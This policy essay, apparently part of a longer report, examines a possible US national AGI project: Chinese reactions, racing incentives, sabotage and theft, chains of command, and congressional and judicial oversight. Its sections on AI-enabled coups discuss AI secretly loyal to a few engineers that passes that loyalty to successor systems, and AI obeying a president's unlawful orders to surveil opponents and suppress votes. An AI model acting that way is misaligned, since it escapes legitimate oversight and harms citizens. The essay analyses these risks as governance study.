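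The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, arguing that Beijing and several provinces have had local AGI initiatives since 2020 and that a national plan of August 2025 tied AGI-linked targets to the country's modernisation. But it also describes spreading AI through the economy as one of the policy's two pillars, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

China doesn't appear to have merged its developers either. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* counted several organisations near the frontier in both countries. China could therefore still respond to an American merger with one of its own.

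The Genesis Mission gives a small hint of how China might react to an American AGI project. Genesis is a collection of science projects and isn't trying to build AGI, yet Fudan University (2026) published an analysis comparing it to the Apollo and Manhattan programmes. This is some evidence of how threatening an American programme can look. On 23 December 2025, a month after President Trump launched Genesis, China launched an AI system that does scientific research on its national supercomputing network. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presents this as a challenge to Genesis, but it is weaker evidence of a reaction because China must have been building the system for much longer than a month.

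Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race will make China join one. If they are right, a national project could start the race that its supporters want to win. But such a project would provoke China less if China is already trying to win that race, as Jamestown argues.

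### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that people use to justify a race, and argue that these make racing extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

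If both are true, China would see a US project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide how close it was, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

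Their argument about losing control is similar. A country gets a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too quickly for others to catch up. That is also when researchers have the least time to make sure they can control it. And even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge would gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China.

This is a strong reply to someone who firmly holds both assumptions. It is much weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage, though losing the race also matters less on that view.

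Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected score is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite unreliable inspections could give a government enough confidence to hold back.

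This result depends heavily on the score of 2 for an American victory. Someone who thinks an American victory would protect democracy might give it a 9, and would then need to be more than 50% sure that China was holding back to favor doing the same. With any score above 10, no amount of trust in China would be enough. The disagreement about racing is therefore largely about how good winning would be.

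### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a national project would invite sabotage. They imagine a guarded desert compound that would be visible to satellites and would have to employ many Chinese nationals. They don't believe China would wait for the project to finish. Aguirre (2025), who opposes anyone building AGI, likewise predicts in *Keep the Future Human* that major powers would not "sit idly by".

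China could start by spying on the project. Insiders could then tamper with its training data or model weights, or hackers could interfere with a training run. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so the project might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. If the sabotage failed, China could attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Building them underground would cost several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and spies and hackers could still get in.

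Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think fear of sabotage might stop any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. They suggest keeping the peace by building data centres far from cities, making clear what kinds of attack each side might carry out, and using the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept inspections.

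The race model suggests that inspections could increase the danger by revealing teams' capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the danger is 50% if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and 67% if they know everyone's. Teams have more reason to fear a close competitor when they know how close it is. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and agreements are the main reason to have inspectors.

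Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would wage preventive war to stop a rival's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could lead to nuclear war. Still, they think a government might take that risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. If so, the danger of attack would be greatest near the end of the project, when its developers needed time to check their work.

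China might sabotage private companies for the same reasons, as Harris and Harris argue in defence of a national project. But merging the companies would increase the danger in two ways. A government that took over its whole AI industry to reach superintelligence first would reveal its intentions, whereas a company's data centres also serve ordinary customers. A successful attack on a single project could also stop all American frontier development, while an attack on one of several companies would leave the others working. The project could reduce this second problem by spreading its chips over several sites.

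Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to work out from the start how the United States could use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking them to attack. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should give priority to diplomacy.

### Theft, and what happened at Los Alamos

A thief who wants a frontier model can choose among several companies, and because the leaders are within weeks of one another, stealing from the worst-protected company is almost as useful as stealing from the best-protected. If each of five companies had an independent 30% chance of losing its weights to China, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them did. A single project with a 50% chance of theft would be rather badly protected, but it would still make theft less likely.

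The government could also protect the companies separately. If this cut each one's risk to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project with the same protection would be safer, with a 10% risk of theft, unless it attracted much more determined thieves.

Forethought expects that China would have a stronger motive to steal the only leading American model, and might attack before the defences were ready. Merging five companies' security systems into one would also not remove four-fifths of the weak points, because the merged project might have just as many employees and buildings. Forethought's researchers think merging is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill to exploit whatever weaknesses remain.

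The Manhattan Project is a useful historical test because it had a single owner, an isolated laboratory at Los Alamos and army security. As Katzke and Futerman point out, it still leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design. Both men worked there legitimately and spied mainly out of political conviction, so security measures meant to keep outsiders out did not stop them. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb.

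This shows that a state can run a secret project and still lose its most important secret, but not that several companies would have kept it better. The project stayed hidden from the American public and most of Congress, so secrecy worked better against the people who might have supervised it than against a foreign power.

A similar leak would probably do more damage today. The Soviet project had the design in 1945 but needed four more years to make the plutonium and build a bomb. A country with a stolen AI model needs only enough chips to run it, and China has many. In the race model, a theft that cut the American lead from 0.8 to 0.1 would raise the danger from 20% to 90%.

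Model weights are easier to guard than a bomb design in one respect, because they are very large files and a project can limit how much data leaves its computers. Fuchs could carry what he knew in his head. The research ideas behind AI are more like his secrets, since an expert can pass them on in conversation. A single project would bring together the best ideas of every company, and one well-placed spy might learn most of them.

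The usual defence is to divide the staff into small groups and tell each only what it needs to know. This would slow research. It would also make it harder for employees to notice if the project's leaders were misusing the AI, because few employees would see enough of the work.

Keeping the project's secrets could itself be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that China may keep pace with the project if Chinese spies can get in, and has more reason to attack if they can't. China might instead learn enough to feel safe without learning enough to catch up. But no American security service would deliberately aim for that, and none could reliably tell how much China had learned.

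## Who would give the orders?

If a project tells employees only what they need to know, only a few people at the top can see everything it does. In an American national project, those people would answer to the president. The danger depends on what the president could make the project do and how many people that would take.

The US government has no national AGI project yet, but it has begun to put someone in charge of AI. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not be a laboratory. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and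 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the force recommends a national project, the advice will come from people who work for the president, who would command the project.

### The chain of command today

Orders would probably pass from the president to a department such as Energy or Defense, then to a project director, the technical staff and finally the AI.

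The department's secretary could ask for a legal opinion, refuse, or resign in public. The president could then dismiss the secretary and look for someone more willing. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to get rid of Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss Cox, but the third official in line did it the same evening. The refusals still caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks, and he resigned the following August.

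The project director might be a military officer, who must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) points out that disobeying a lawful order can bring five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. An officer who is unsure whether an order is lawful therefore has a strong reason to obey. A civilian director would have more protection. Federal law forbids agencies to punish most employees for refusing an order that would make them break the law. But the law does not cover the main intelligence agencies, and the president can exempt other bodies that mostly do intelligence work.

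Technical staff could complain to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a department, and through that office to Congress. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025, and an employee who leaked secrets to a newspaper could go to prison. The staff's main power is that the project cannot run without them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

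Today's AI models sometimes refuse requests too, but their developers decide which requests they should refuse, and can retrain a model that refuses too much. If the president controlled the developer, he could order the retraining, though he would still need engineers to do it.

### When AI replaces the staff

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

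In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and that any of these groups can bring him down by refusing to cooperate. Davidson and Hadshar, like Aschenbrenner, think advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse.

An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out if it needs fewer people's cooperation. For illustration, suppose it needs 20 people, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI takes over 18 of the jobs, only two people have to agree, and the chance rises to 81%.

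In reality people influence each other, and a leader can replace those who refuse. But replacing them takes time and attracts attention, as Nixon found. Twenty copies of one AI model would not restore the safeguard that people's ability to refuse provides, even if the model sometimes refused orders. The copies would have the same training, so they would probably all obey or all refuse.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely. The first is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A government might have a legitimate reason to build it, since armies and departments are supposed to follow their leaders. But a human official swears loyalty to the Constitution and can distinguish a president's lawful orders from an order to help him stay in office illegally. AI trained only to obey the president would follow both kinds of order.

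The second risk is secret loyalties. The president might be the victim if a few of the project's engineers had made its AI secretly loyal to themselves, because he couldn't tell from the official chain of command whom it really obeyed. Secret loyalties could matter more as AI does more of the work of building its successors, because a disloyal system might pass its loyalty on to them.

The last is exclusive access to AI that is good at things like strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. A merger would make this more likely by removing the project's domestic competitors.

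### How much Truman decided

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. A Military Policy Committee of three men supervised him: the engineer Vannevar Bush, a general and an admiral. Groves had wide freedom in carrying out its decisions. He controlled the project's sites, its contractors and much of its security, and by 1945 he was also helping to plan the use of the bomb.

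Truman got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb, a 45-minute meeting, on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president. Knight-Boyle reports that Truman read a memorandum in which Groves assumed the United States would use the bomb against Japan. Three months later Groves drafted the order for the attacks, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. The order allowed the air force to drop the first bomb on any of four cities after about 3 August and to drop more as soon as they were ready, so nobody had to ask the president again before the attack on Nagasaki. Truman could have stopped the bombings, and Groves later called the president's part in them "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

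Groves also had some control over what reached the president. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. The petition went through Groves, who held it until the beginning of August, and Truman never saw it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Few if any of his colleagues left too, and the work continued.

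Once Truman wanted control, though, he got it in a day. On 10 August Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied that this one needed the president's express authority. Groves had to obey, because he couldn't use the bomb without the army's aircraft and crews. The director of an AGI project might not depend on anyone in that way. If the AI obeyed the director personally, a president who learned about its abilities as late as Truman learned about the bomb might be too late to take command.

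### The president and nuclear weapons

Since 1945 the United States has dealt with this danger by letting only the president decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to choose when to drop a bomb, and in 1948 the National Security Council made presidential control formal policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order.

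Further down the chain of command, the two-person rule requires two officers to turn their keys together to launch a land-based missile. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five such crews, and the votes of any two are enough, so the missiles would launch even if all six officers in the other three crews refused. The rule prevents an officer from starting a war alone, but it does not help officers stop a president from doing so. Knight-Boyle adds that launch crews work underground with almost no information about why an order has come, so they cannot judge whether it is legal.

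That leaves the senior officers who receive the order first. General Robert Kehler, who used to command the country's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked the president for more information before doing anything. He called it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to change an order than to make the military refuse it.

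Officials have sometimes tried to add their own safeguards. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked for something similar in January 2021. Neither man had the authority to stop a launch, and their subordinates would have had no duty to wait for them.

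Giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons made sense when the main fear was a reckless general. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that past reforms tried to prevent unauthorised launches, whereas today's proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike by the president. If an AGI project copied only the rule that two people must turn their keys together, it could guard against rogue staff but not against its own leader. For example, Harris and Harris want nobody to use a highly persuasive model alone, but a second person is little help if both take orders from the same boss.

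### One order, three designs

Suppose a president who expects to lose an election tells the project to read the opposition leaders' private messages and to write personal messages persuading their supporters not to vote. He says that foreign agents have infiltrated their party. Today he would need lawyers, analysts, engineers and probably telephone companies to cooperate, some of them for months.

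If the AI obeys the president, he can type the instructions himself, and the secretary and the director have no chance to refuse them. Technicians might see that the system is busy, but they might not know what it is doing, particularly if he has told it to keep the work secret. The advantage of this design is that voters chose the commander and no director can use the AI against him, but he can still use it against the voters.

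If the AI obeys the director, the president has to go through the director to give it orders. The president could replace a director who refused, but that would probably take some days and cause a scandal. The country had roughly this protection in 1973, and it would disappear if the president had already chosen a loyal director. The opposite danger is that the director gives the same orders for his own reasons. The president could stop him by dismissing him only if the AI obeyed whoever held the office, because an AI loyal to him personally would go on obeying him.

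An AI that must refuse unlawful orders should reject the first instruction, because the government generally needs a warrant to read Americans' private messages. The president might then produce an opinion from his own Justice Department that he doesn't need one. This happened after the attacks of September 2001, when George W. Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants, and Justice Department lawyers called it legal. In 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify part of the programme. Bush changed it after Comey and several others prepared to resign.

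An AI that accepted any legal opinion the president's lawyers wrote would be a weak safeguard. One that relied on its own reading of the law could overrule an elected president, and might be wrong. It would also worry people who fear AI takeover, since it would sometimes disobey the people in charge of it. A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The AI could refuse to read private messages until a court confirmed that a judge had issued a warrant, which would leave the decision to someone outside the president's chain of command.

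The second instruction is harder. Trying to persuade people is usually legal. Federal law limits campaigning by officials, but the president could describe the messages as warnings about foreign interference. Anthropic raised the same problem about surveillance in its dispute with the Pentagon. A duty to obey the law does not help much where the law has a gap, so this design would also need explicit prohibitions, such as a ban on using the AI to influence American elections.

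The president could also order the staff to train a new version without any of these rules. This is the most obvious way around the design, but it would bring people back into the chain of command. The engineers could refuse or report the order, as long as the project still needed engineers to train its AI.

### Command by committee

Several people could also command the AI together. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, a fictional forecast, the US government combines the leading AI projects under a company called OpenBrain. The merged project builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials. The members agree that the AI must not help any one of them gain power over the rest.

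In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), the forecasters call the committee's extreme power a "less-than-desirable" part of the story, even though the company's chief executive is only one member and so cannot become dictator by himself.

The president's two instructions would need the committee's approval, and the company's leaders might refuse to carry them out, or at least leak them. But if the president had appointed most of the committee's members, or could dismiss them, he would have a majority. The rules in the story also protect the members from each other much better than they protect the public, because nothing in them would stop the whole committee from agreeing to keep its power permanently.

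### Whether two signatures would be too slow

Critics of divided command usually object that it could fail when the country most needs a decision. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. The former CIA director Michael Hayden has said that the nuclear system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. Knight-Boyle warns that a second official with a veto might be dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree. She also thinks such a veto might be unconstitutional, and that a defense secretary would be a poor check on the president who appointed them.

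An attack by a rival's AI could leave even less time to respond than a missile would. If hackers were shutting down the power grid, for instance, waiting for two officials to find each other could be disastrous.

Most orders, however, such as one to read an opposition party's messages, do not have to be carried out within minutes. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed a rule for nuclear weapons that makes a similar distinction. The defense secretary would have to certify that a launch order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal, unless the country was under attack. An AGI project could similarly let its AI block a cyberattack at once, under instructions that several people had approved in advance, but require two signatures before it attacked anyone or did anything to Americans. Each signatory could have deputies in different places, and either signatory could stop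 an operation alone, since stopping one is usually safer than starting it. The second signature would not be much use if the president could dismiss the person giving it, and preventing that might take a constitutional fight.

The exception for emergencies would be the weakest part of the rule, because someone has to decide what counts as an attack. Knight-Boyle raises this problem about nuclear weapons, but satellites and radar can at least detect a launched missile. The president in the example already claims that foreign agents have infiltrated the opposition, and he could call that an attack. Emergency orders could expire after, say, 48 hours unless the second official approved them, but if the election was the next day, he would need only one order, because it would still be in force during the vote.

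## Could legislatures and courts check a secret project?

Congress and the courts don't take orders from the president, so they could in principle stop him from misusing a national AGI project even if everyone inside it obeyed him. But first they would have to find out what he was doing. When Congress funded the Manhattan Project, few of its members knew it existed.

### Hiding the bomb from Congress

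The army first funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for the Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production", a vague heading in the military budget. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead, and the project needed more money than they could divert. They asked a few congressional leaders to hide $800 million under "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes the secret meetings at which Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush made the request. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. An hour before his meeting, one senator got a phone call telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson found no debate about the item in either chamber.

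Other members of Congress noticed that something was going on, because the Manhattan Project employed about 120,000 people. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Patterson described growing impatience among members who could learn nothing officially (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). He had just asked a House subcommittee to let him move more money to the project. He told them that the work had already cost $1.2 billion and was vital to winning the war, but refused to answer several of their other questions, and they raised no objection.

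Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military spending, was more persistent. He visited army sites at his own expense to look for waste, and he threatened to demand an investigation of this project. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he didn't know what the project was himself. Patterson then advised Stimson to show Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". With those figures, Engel could check whether the army had overpaid, but not what the project was for. He eventually visited the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. General Groves later wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked if the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns against believing everything Groves said.

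Senator Harry Truman had more power than Engel because he led a special committee on waste in the defence programme, and the committee could issue subpoenas, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts that Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. At one point the committee decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused.

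Truman had good reason to trust Stimson in the middle of a war, and Stimson was protecting a real secret. But Stimson would have made much the same request if he had been hiding a scandal. Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, thinks the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

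In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the nuclear programme and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reports that some scholars consider the joint committee the most powerful in the history of Congress.

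The Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. Every bill about atomic energy went to the committee, which could send the same text to both chambers. If the chambers then passed different versions, committee members negotiated the compromise. The committee usually had about 20 staff, while a 1946 law allowed most committees ten. From 1951, some of the Commission's decisions, such as sharing secret data with other countries, could take effect only after the committee had 30 days to consider them.

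These powers let the committee influence decisions before the Commission had made them. It could also put pressure on officials who withheld information from it. Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953, withheld some information because he was also the president's confidential adviser. After years of conflict with the committee, he turned down another term in 1958. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how the Commission should work.

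But most of Congress remained ignorant. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were, and found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Other committees couldn't see the Joint Committee's restricted data, so they couldn't easily challenge its judgement.

The committee needed challenging, because its members strongly believed in nuclear power and pushed the Commission to expand. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear programme, had over the people supposed to supervise it. One member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody quite knew which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

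Growing worries about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons turned other members of Congress against the joint committee. Both chambers voted to abolish it in August 1977, and the law took effect when the president approved it on 20 September (U.S. Congress, 1977). According to the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the duty to inform Congress then became a duty to inform its ordinary committees. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress could not veto executive decisions without passing a law, so a new joint committee could not have all the powers of the old one.

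The Joint Committee shows that Congress can supervise a secret technology closely if it has the staff and a legal right to information. The committee later failed because its members liked the technology too much. An AI committee whose members put beating China above everything else might fail in the same way, even with full information about the project. Giving a second committee access would help, but it would also give spies more people to target.

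### What Congress can see today

Much of the present oversight system dates from the 1970s. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly obtained copies of millions of telegrams over 30 years. Each chamber then created a permanent intelligence committee. A 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, required the government to get orders from a special court for most national-security wiretaps inside the country. In 1980, Congress gave the new committees the right to be kept "fully and currently informed", which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had previously held.

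If the Pentagon ran a secret AGI project, it would probably make it a special access programme. To learn about such a programme, a person needs specific permission as well as a security clearance. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services and appropriations committees at least 30 days before starting one, and to report on these programmes every year. If the defense secretary decides that a full report would harm national security, he can limit the information to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

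A different rule covers covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president normally has to tell both intelligence committees about it. In extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. This rule might apply if the project secretly sabotaged a Chinese data centre, but it probably would not apply to training the AI.

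None of the people who get these briefings can veto a programme, and they may struggle to understand it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about President Bush's warrantless surveillance, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he could not consult his staff, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. He put a copy in a safe, and the programme continued. A senator who had to judge an AI system's test results without staff would be in a worse position.

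Rockefeller could have made the programme public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee hearing. But a member who revealed an AGI project might lose access to further secrets, the chamber could expel him, and the disclosure might help China. He would have to be very sure that something was wrong, which is difficult after one briefing without advisers.

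Inspectors general can examine a department's documents, interview its staff and report what they find to Congress. They can't order the department to stop a programme, so they mostly help by informing Congress, which would have to stop it itself. The defense secretary can block an investigation by his department's inspector general on national security grounds, but he has to explain why to Congress.

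Congress can check a secret project by cutting off its money. In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in Angola's civil war. Some members of Congress had learned of the operation in classified briefings, and newspapers then reported it. In December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to forbid further spending on the operation, and the House agreed in January. President Ford opposed the ban but signed it because it was part of the defence budget.

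Congress might find it harder to stop an AGI project by cutting its funding. If private investors paid for most of the computing, as Harris and Harris suggest, cutting public funding might remove the project's guards and inspectors without stopping the training. Congress could still ban the training, but the president could veto the ban.

### What courts can stop

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued at once. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman this power, and he returned the mills.

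Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Five years before the case, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided not to.

By Jackson's test, a president who seized the AI companies without any law authorizing it would probably lose in court. If Congress had created the project, he would probably win. If he relied on the Defense Production Act, the result would depend on how broadly the judges read it. The steel owners knew that the government had taken their mills, and they sued to get them back. But the AI companies might never sue, since Aschenbrenner expects them to merge more or less voluntarily, and their shareholders might profit.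 *Youngstown* also does little to limit what a president does with a project he controls legally.

Someone who objected to how the president used the AI would have trouble getting evidence. In 1948 an air force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The air force refused to give them the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could withhold evidence if there was a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. It also said judges should not automatically insist on reading such evidence. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found the report, which had been declassified. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it showed that the air force had not fitted heat shields intended to prevent engine fires.

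Many cases about secret programmes fail before the judge reaches the question of evidence, because people can sue only over a concrete injury to themselves, a requirement called standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists argued that the NSA was probably intercepting their calls to clients and sources abroad. The Supreme Court required them to show that interception was certainly about to happen. They could not, because the government kept its list of targets secret, and they lost by five votes to four. A voter who received a persuasive message written by the project's AI would have the same difficulty, since he might not know that an AI had written it.

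Members of Congress cannot easily get around this problem. In 1997 the Supreme Court dismissed a case in which six members claimed that a new law had weakened their power. The Court found that none of them had suffered a personal injury. A company is better placed to sue if the government acts against it openly, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Courts have been more useful when a secret programme needed their permission to continue. In 2011 the NSA told the surveillance court that one of its programmes was collecting tens of thousands of Americans' purely domestic emails a year. Nobody had sued, and the public didn't know, but the programme needed the court's approval every year. Judge John Bates ruled that the way the programme handled these emails violated the Constitution. The NSA changed how it handled them and later deleted those it had already collected.

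This is probably the best example of a court changing a secret programme, but the judge still depended on what the agency told him. Bates complained that it was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to seriously misdescribing the scale of a major programme. A court supervising an AGI project would need its own technical experts, with access to the system, to avoid depending on the project in the same way.

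### The fight over an AI committee

Several senators now want Congress to have a committee on AI. Ruben Gallego asked for one on 9 September 2026, and Ben Ray Luján followed on 24 September. Luján said his committee would "complement, not displace" existing committees (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). It would hold hearings and coordinate their work, but his letter didn't say who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover.

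After the midterm elections, John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Senate leader to support a select committee. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that he also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight. Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Lau and colleagues say that Schumer has not taken a position.

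The leaders of existing committees are much less keen. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). The Democrat Ron Wyden and the independent Bernie Sanders, who are expected to lead other Senate committees from January, did not immediately endorse the idea. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. The House could settle the matter in the rules it adopts in January, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

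The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but there are other reasons to doubt a new committee. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier AI working groups and committees produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. In 2004 the September 11 commission suggested a joint committee on intelligence, modelled on the one for atomic energy. A senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). The Senate reformed its own committees instead.

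A committee's legal basis may matter more than whether it is joint or select. The House or Senate can create a select committee by its own vote. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was strong partly because a law required the executive to keep it informed. A similar law for AI would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. So the committee that Democrats could most easily create would resemble Truman's, with subpoena power but no automatic right to know what a secret project was doing.

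Congressional committees will issue many subpoenas from January, but The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) points out that a chair cannot force the administration to comply. Secrecy can also keep out the best-informed members. Republicans recently dropped the House Intelligence Committee from the questioning of Nvidia's chief executive about how the company's chips reached China. The committee's chairman said that classified material might come up in the unclassified sessions, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing As Democrats Question* (2026). The committee's Republicans promised a separate classified session, but its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, complained that excluding the committee might delay getting to the truth.

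### Whether hearings could keep up

A delay of a few months can be harmless when Congress is investigating old chip sales, but it would matter much more if Congress were investigating a project whose AI was improving every few weeks. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. The White House told him not to testify, and the courts took so long that he appeared only in June 2021, after Trump had left office. At the recent pace, the lead in AI could change hands more than a dozen times during a delay that long.

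Annual reports would also be too slow. If AI made research ten times faster, each report would cover about ten years of progress at the old pace. Even the 30 days' notice before a new special access programme would be long enough for about ten months of progress at that pace. The Pentagon might not have to give notice again when the AI became much more powerful, since it would still be the same programme.

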